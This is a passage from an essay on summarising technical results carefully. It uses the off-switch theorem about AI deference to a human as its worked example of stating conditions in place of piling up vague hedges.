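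### The cost of being careful

The accurate summary of the off-switch theorem is about 80 words long, compared with nine for the slogan. Many readers will stop before the end of the summary, and people who repeat it will shorten it. Careful wording may also make a result seem less important, as it did for the readers in DeJesus's experiments. But Sumner and colleagues found that press releases with caveats were no less likely to lead to news coverage.

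Turner complained about this drawback when Givoli pressed him to qualify his claims further. He said he had already hedged far more carefully than most work he could recall, and that "at some point, you're hedging too much". He said he would add more qualifications only if he had made a specific, blatant oversight.

A summary can contain many hedges without helping the reader. "The theorem may suggest that uncertain robots could be safer" has three hedges and no conditions, so a reader can't tell when it would fail. Givoli was mainly asking for a reasonably simple description of the environments that the theorems cover, rather than more hedges. Stating a condition gives readers something to check and can replace several hedges.

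A one-sentence summary should include the conditions that readers are most likely to doubt, because people who quote it will rarely quote the paragraph that follows. One possible summary of the off-switch theorem is "A robot that aims to help a person, and recognizes that its plan might harm her, does better by deferring to her if she judges well enough." This leaves out the harm that delay can cause, which matters for a self-driving car but much less for a system that drafts letters.

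Few readers have time to check a theorem as thoroughly as Givoli did, but in ten minutes they can look up how the paper defines the most striking word in the summary, then try to think of a case that fits the summary but not the definition. For the off-switch game, looking up "rational" is enough to suggest the toddler as such a case.
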